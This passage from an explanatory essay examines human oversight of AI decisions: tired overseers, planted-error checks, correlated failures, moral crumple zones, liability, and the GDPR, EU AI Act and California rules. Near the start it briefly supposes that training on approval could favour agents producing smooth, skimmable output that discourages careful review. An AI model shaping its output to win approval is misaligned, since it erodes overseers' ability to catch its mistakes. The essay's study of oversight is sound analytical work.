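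Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the AI's training. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system has done well. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, further training may favour agents that produce smooth summaries and plans that are easy to skim, making careful review even less likely. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

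They propose six kinds of remedy and recommend using several together:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The overseer records her own decision before seeing the agent's |
| Fewer, better decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes at once |
| Monitoring the overseer | Managers plant known errors to see whether she catches them |
| Training | She regularly does the work without AI |
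| Scheduling | She takes breaks and rotates between tasks |
| Role design | She doesn't benefit from approving the agent's work |

One objection they consider is that people will adapt, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree these would help, but point out that a tired person is unlikely to read them.

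The paper argues for a position and does not test its whole package of remedies. Some of the remedies, such as asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer, have a mixed record. The paper acknowledges that managers could use monitoring data to rate staff, and that overseers may learn to do well on the measure without checking any better.

Planting errors is probably the most useful proposal for an office that doesn't know whether its overseers are helping. If the tax office slips 50 wrong verdicts into an auditor's normal work and she catches 30, it can estimate how often she catches the program's mistakes without waiting years to learn the truth about real returns. It would also have to count how many correct verdicts she overturns. But the office can only plant kinds of mistakes it already knows about, and the program may make others.

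When the AI is better, regular practice without it means more wrong decisions. The program is right on 86 returns in 100 and an auditor on 80, so having her decide one return in ten alone would mean about six fewer correct verdicts per thousand returns. The office could avoid much of that loss by running the program on the same returns afterwards and rechecking those where the two disagree. How much practice she would need to keep her skills is unknown, and the colonoscopy study can't show this because it compared only two short periods.

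## Which decisions should people keep even when the AI is more accurate?

Leaving decisions to people who are less accurate than the AI leads to more mistakes, and the people affected by the decisions are usually the ones harmed. In the tax office, the program is right on 86 returns in 100 and an auditor on 80. If the auditors decided 10,000 returns alone, they would make 600 more mistakes than the program, and some of those would be accusations against honest taxpayers. A reason for keeping the auditors in charge has to outweigh the harm from those extra mistakes.

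Even when an AI system is more accurate, people have a strong claim to choose its goals, settle trade-offs in their own lives, hear appeals, and stop the system if it may be doing serious harm. They have a much weaker claim to approve every prediction.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

An AI's accuracy score covers only what its developers measured, which may not be what people care about. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) discusses two American examples. COMPAS, which judges consult about bail and sentencing, predicts whether police will arrest a defendant within two years. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years because of neglect or abuse. But an arrest isn't the same as a crime, and some abused children stay at home. If police arrest people more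 readily in one district than in another for the same conduct, a program could predict arrests perfectly and still misjudge who is dangerous.

This is a good reason to distrust the score, but not necessarily to prefer the person. A judge who learned from the same arrests may have the same bias, and she may never have stated clearly what she is trying to predict. It would be more useful to find a better measure and test both the person and the program on it. The tax office could count the money it wrongly demands as well as its wrong verdicts. If the program still does better, the objection is no longer a reason to prefer the auditors. Green similarly argues that if an algorithm ignores something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm, because people don't reliably make up for the omission case by case.

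The objection is harder to answer when nobody can measure the real goal, such as educating a child well. An AI may then predict a substitute, such as exam results, better than people do without making better decisions.

### Separating the prediction from the choice

Two patients with the same illness and the same chances may reasonably choose different treatments. Suppose a patient with throat cancer can have surgery, which would remove her voice box, or radiotherapy, which would preserve her voice but is less likely to save her life. Suppose also that an AI estimates her chance of surviving five years at 80% with surgery and 70% with radiotherapy, while her doctor, who is less accurate, estimates 75% and 72%.

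Those figures are the predictive part of the decision. The value judgment is how much worse life without her voice would be. Give survival with her voice a value of 1, death a value of 0, and survival without her voice a value of *v*. On the AI's figures, surgery is better for her when

0.80*v* > 0.70

which means that *v* must be above 0.875. On the doctor's figures, it must be above 0.96.

| Patient's value for life without her voice | Better choice on the AI's figures | Better choice on the doctor's figures |
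|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Radiotherapy | Radiotherapy |
| 0.90 | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
| 0.98 | Surgery | Surgery |

A system that maximised survival would recommend surgery to all three patients, which would be bad advice for the first even if its predictions were perfect. But the second patient would be worse off relying on the doctor's predictions, because they would lead her to refuse an operation she would want if she knew the true chances. Respect for her preferences is therefore a reason to use the more accurate predictions and let her choose. It doesn't justify letting the doctor overrule the AI's figures or letting the doctor's own feelings about losing one's voice decide.

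In practice, the two parts are harder to separate. The developers made a value judgment when they chose to predict five-year survival rather than pain or the ability to swallow. Predictions can also change how people weigh their goals. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight than they otherwise would, relative to other considerations, in simulated decisions. Similarly, a patient who sees only survival figures may focus on survival. Adding predictions about speech and pain might help correct this.

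She may also be wrong about how she would feel without a voice. An AI trained on former patients' reports might predict that she would adapt better than she expects. She should hear this, but she can still refuse the operation, because she is the one who will live with the result. If she were unconscious and had left no instructions, someone would have to estimate her wishes, and the accuracy of that estimate would matter again.

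Public bodies make value judgments too. The tax office's managers or the legislature can openly decide how many missed frauds are as bad as one false accusation and have the program apply that ratio to every return. If auditors decide individually, each may apply a different ratio.

### Reasons, appeals and the right to a human decider

A taxpayer may have a right to know the reason for her bill and to dispute the bill, even if it is correct. Knowing the reason helps her find mistakes and check whether the tax office followed the law. But neither right requires a person to make the first decision, since people can hear appeals against a program's decisions.

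Suppose half of all wrong verdicts are false accusations, 40% of the people wrongly accused appeal, and appeals clear 80% of those. For 10,000 returns, the results would be:

| | Program decides first | Auditors decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| False accusations | 700 | 1,000 |
| People cleared on appeal | 224 | 320 |
| People still wrongly accused | 476 | 680 |

With the same appeal process, the program leaves 204 fewer people wrongly accused. An appeal also lets the taxpayer supply facts the program lacked, such as a fire at her restaurant. But nobody appeals a missed fraud, so the office would still need random audits.

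Green thinks a right to human review after the fact gives weak protection. People have to ask for it after the decision has harmed them, many don't know how or can't afford to, and a remedy can take a long time. These are serious problems, though they also affect appeals against human decisions. The office could reduce them by explaining every accusation in plain language and not collecting disputed money until the appeal is over.

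Some people want a human to decide even if an appeal is available. Green cites research in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. That harm is real, but it could shrink as people get used to such systems, and it has to be weighed against the harm to people whom a less accurate judge wrongly detains. Green also cites a philosophical argument that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context. This argument applies better to a sentencing hearing than to checking the arithmetic on a tax return.

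People should keep the few decisions that get their authority from human participation. An election would still be necessary even if a program could predict its result perfectly, because the votes entitle the winner to govern. The same reasoning applies to a legislature's choice of tax rates, but not to their routine application.

### Who answers for a mistake?

A program can't pay compensation or accept punishment, so a person or an organisation has to answer for its mistakes. An organisation that has a person make each decision for this reason, as people sometimes argue it must, risks choosing someone with little control over the result. She then becomes the "moral crumple zone" described earlier.

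*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the idea through several accidents. In one, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and a related reading misled them into thinking the system had too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the designers had built a control room that hid the information the operators needed, and managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks.

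In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots did not understand what was happening, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew about the problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish argues that automation has divided control between people and machines, but the way we assign responsibility has not changed to match. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, even though software controls it for most of a flight.

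She found the same pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and its automatic braking was switched off. Attention still turned to the safety driver, and the local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault.

Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, the press blamed the computer. Investigators had spent months finding the cause before the public heard about the overdoses. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Her cases concern public blame, not legal liability, and she chose them to explain a concept, so they don't show how common the problem is.

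Naming a human decider doesn't guarantee accountability. The head of a tax office, for example, chooses its AI program, decides how many returns each auditor must review, and can change either. She can explain those choices and pay compensation from the office's budget. An auditor should answer for a verdict only if she had the time, information and authority to reach a different one.

### Rare and shared failures

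An average score may not reveal a small chance of disaster. Suppose an AI makes 60 fewer ordinary mistakes than a person in every 1,000 decisions, and testers have seen no disasters in 3,000 trials. At 95% confidence, the AI's disaster rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. If one disaster is worse than 60 ordinary mistakes, the trials haven't shown that the AI is safer.

People also cause disasters, so a person isn't necessarily safer than the AI. But a profession may have decades of records of its own failures and only a few months' experience with the AI. A sensible compromise is to let the AI make reversible decisions and require separate approval for the few that could do irreparable harm. This works only if the person giving approval can recognise the danger.

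Copies of the same AI can also fail together. Suppose a new infection reaches 500 hospitals. Doctors at each hospital have a 20% chance of missing it, independently of the others. There is only a 5% chance that the AI can't recognise it, but if it can't, every copy will miss it. On average, 100 hospitals would miss the infection if they relied on doctors, and 25 would if they relied on the AI.

If each hospital's patients benefit only from their own diagnosis, the AI is better. But if a single alert is enough to start a national response, the doctors are safer. With doctors, at least one hospital will almost certainly notice, while with the AI there is a 5% chance that none will.

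The hospitals can avoid this without giving up the AI. If doctors at ten of them worked without it, the chance that all ten would miss the infection would be about one in ten million. The real chance would be higher, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and tend to make similar mistakes. Still, a small independent group could provide most of the protection with little loss of accuracy. A second AI might provide less, since different models often fail on the same cases. One advantage of shared software is that developers can correct a known fault in every copy at once.

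### How an oversight rule can protect a bad system

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. His main argument is that these policies, which governments rely on to make algorithms acceptable, have two flaws.

The first flaw is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. In a trial of live facial recognition in London, for instance, police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The second flaw follows from the first. When critics consider an algorithm inaccurate or unfair, an agency can weaken their objections by promising that a person will have the final say, even though nobody has corrected the algorithm. If something then goes wrong, the agency can blame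 that person.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they must not change any.

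In Detroit, a facial recognition match led police to arrest an innocent man. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The department disciplined two of those involved. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers did investigate badly, but blaming only them ignored the department's decision to use the system.

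Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is reliable and suits the decision, and test whether people can oversee it as planned. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the proposal. For decisions that need little discretion, Green accepts that a trustworthy algorithm could decide mostly or entirely alone, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse.

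He argues convincingly that a reviewer's presence should not be treated as evidence of safety, but his critique is less convincing as a guide to what an agency should do while the evidence is incomplete. In mixed cases, such as a trustworthy algorithm for a decision that needs discretion, he would leave the decision with people until research shows that the algorithm helps them. But if people decide poorly without the algorithm, those affected will suffer from the extra mistakes in the meantime. An agency should have to produce evidence for its existing human process too.

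### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The rule has several exceptions. According to regulators' guidance, which Green quotes, it still applies when human involvement is only a token gesture.

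The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated credit scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so treating it as mere preparation for the bank's decision would have left a gap in the law. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it.

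In a second case, described in *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that people in her position have a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used their data to reach its result.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems that it classifies as high-risk. The text of European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

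- understand the system's abilities and limits
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that organisations using high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

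These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Most systems in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

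A new California law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a term the law doesn't define, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If that person can't corroborate the result, the employer may not use it.

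National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that flags a worker as chronically absent. A reviewer who checks the worker's file and finds that he was on protected leave must reject the flag. The check is useful because the file contains a fact the system lacked.

| Rule | Must a person take part? | Can she override the system? | Must anyone prove that oversight works? |
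|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, according to regulators' guidance | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Someone must be able to oversee the system, but need not approve each decision | Yes, and she can stop it | The design must allow effective oversight, but the article sets no test of overseers' results |
| California's SB 947 | Yes, if the employer relies primarily on the system | Yes, and she must reject results she can't corroborate | No, though each result needs supporting evidence |

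An employer or public body could therefore comply with all three rules even if its reviewers made decisions worse. If a system is right 99% of the time, even a careful reviewer will agree with it almost every time. Some of the guidance that Green surveyed may therefore mislead regulators, because it treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the person isn't really deciding. Planting errors in the system's output would help distinguish a careful reviewer from someone who approves everything without looking.

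### How liability affects a doctor's choice

Fear of being sued can lead a doctor to follow or reject an AI's advice for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. In many countries, a court deciding whether a doctor was negligent compares her conduct with what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. Usual practice is therefore a good defence, and departing from it needs a justification. The likely effects are:

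| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Her position if the patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | Follows it | Strong, because usual practice and the AI both support her |
| Usual treatment | Rejects it | Weak, because she departed from both |
| Unusual treatment | Follows it | Exposed, because she has to justify relying on the AI |
| Unusual treatment | Rejects it | Fairly strong, but weaker once doctors normally follow such advice |

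A doctor who wants to avoid blame will tend to use the AI to confirm the usual treatment and ignore it when it recommends something else. That wastes much of the benefit of an AI that can detect when the usual treatment is wrong. If following AI becomes normal practice, doctors could instead feel pressure to accept its advice, because rejecting it leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use. A doctor may then follow the advice even when she knows a fact that the AI doesn't have.

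Suppose an AI recommends an unusual treatment for 100 patients and is right about 70 of them. A doctor who always rejects such advice fails those 70, and one who always follows it fails the other 30. Neither uses her own judgment, which is the reason for having her there. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show how often doctors act on them. The bail judge study described earlier offers some indirect support, since its results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge expects.

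Requiring a doctor to decide doesn't remove the problem. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. A doctor can comply by considering the AI's advice and agreeing with it, but if the advice is wrong, she may still be the one the patient sues.

Matching liability to control would be fairer. The developer could answer for defects in the model, and the hospital for choosing it, testing it and giving staff enough time to use it properly. The doctor would answer for examining the patient, passing on what she found and explaining the options. If she overrode the AI, a court would consider whether her reason was sound given what she knew at the time. Patients might find it harder to prove which of the three was at fault, so the hospital could compensate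 them first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.
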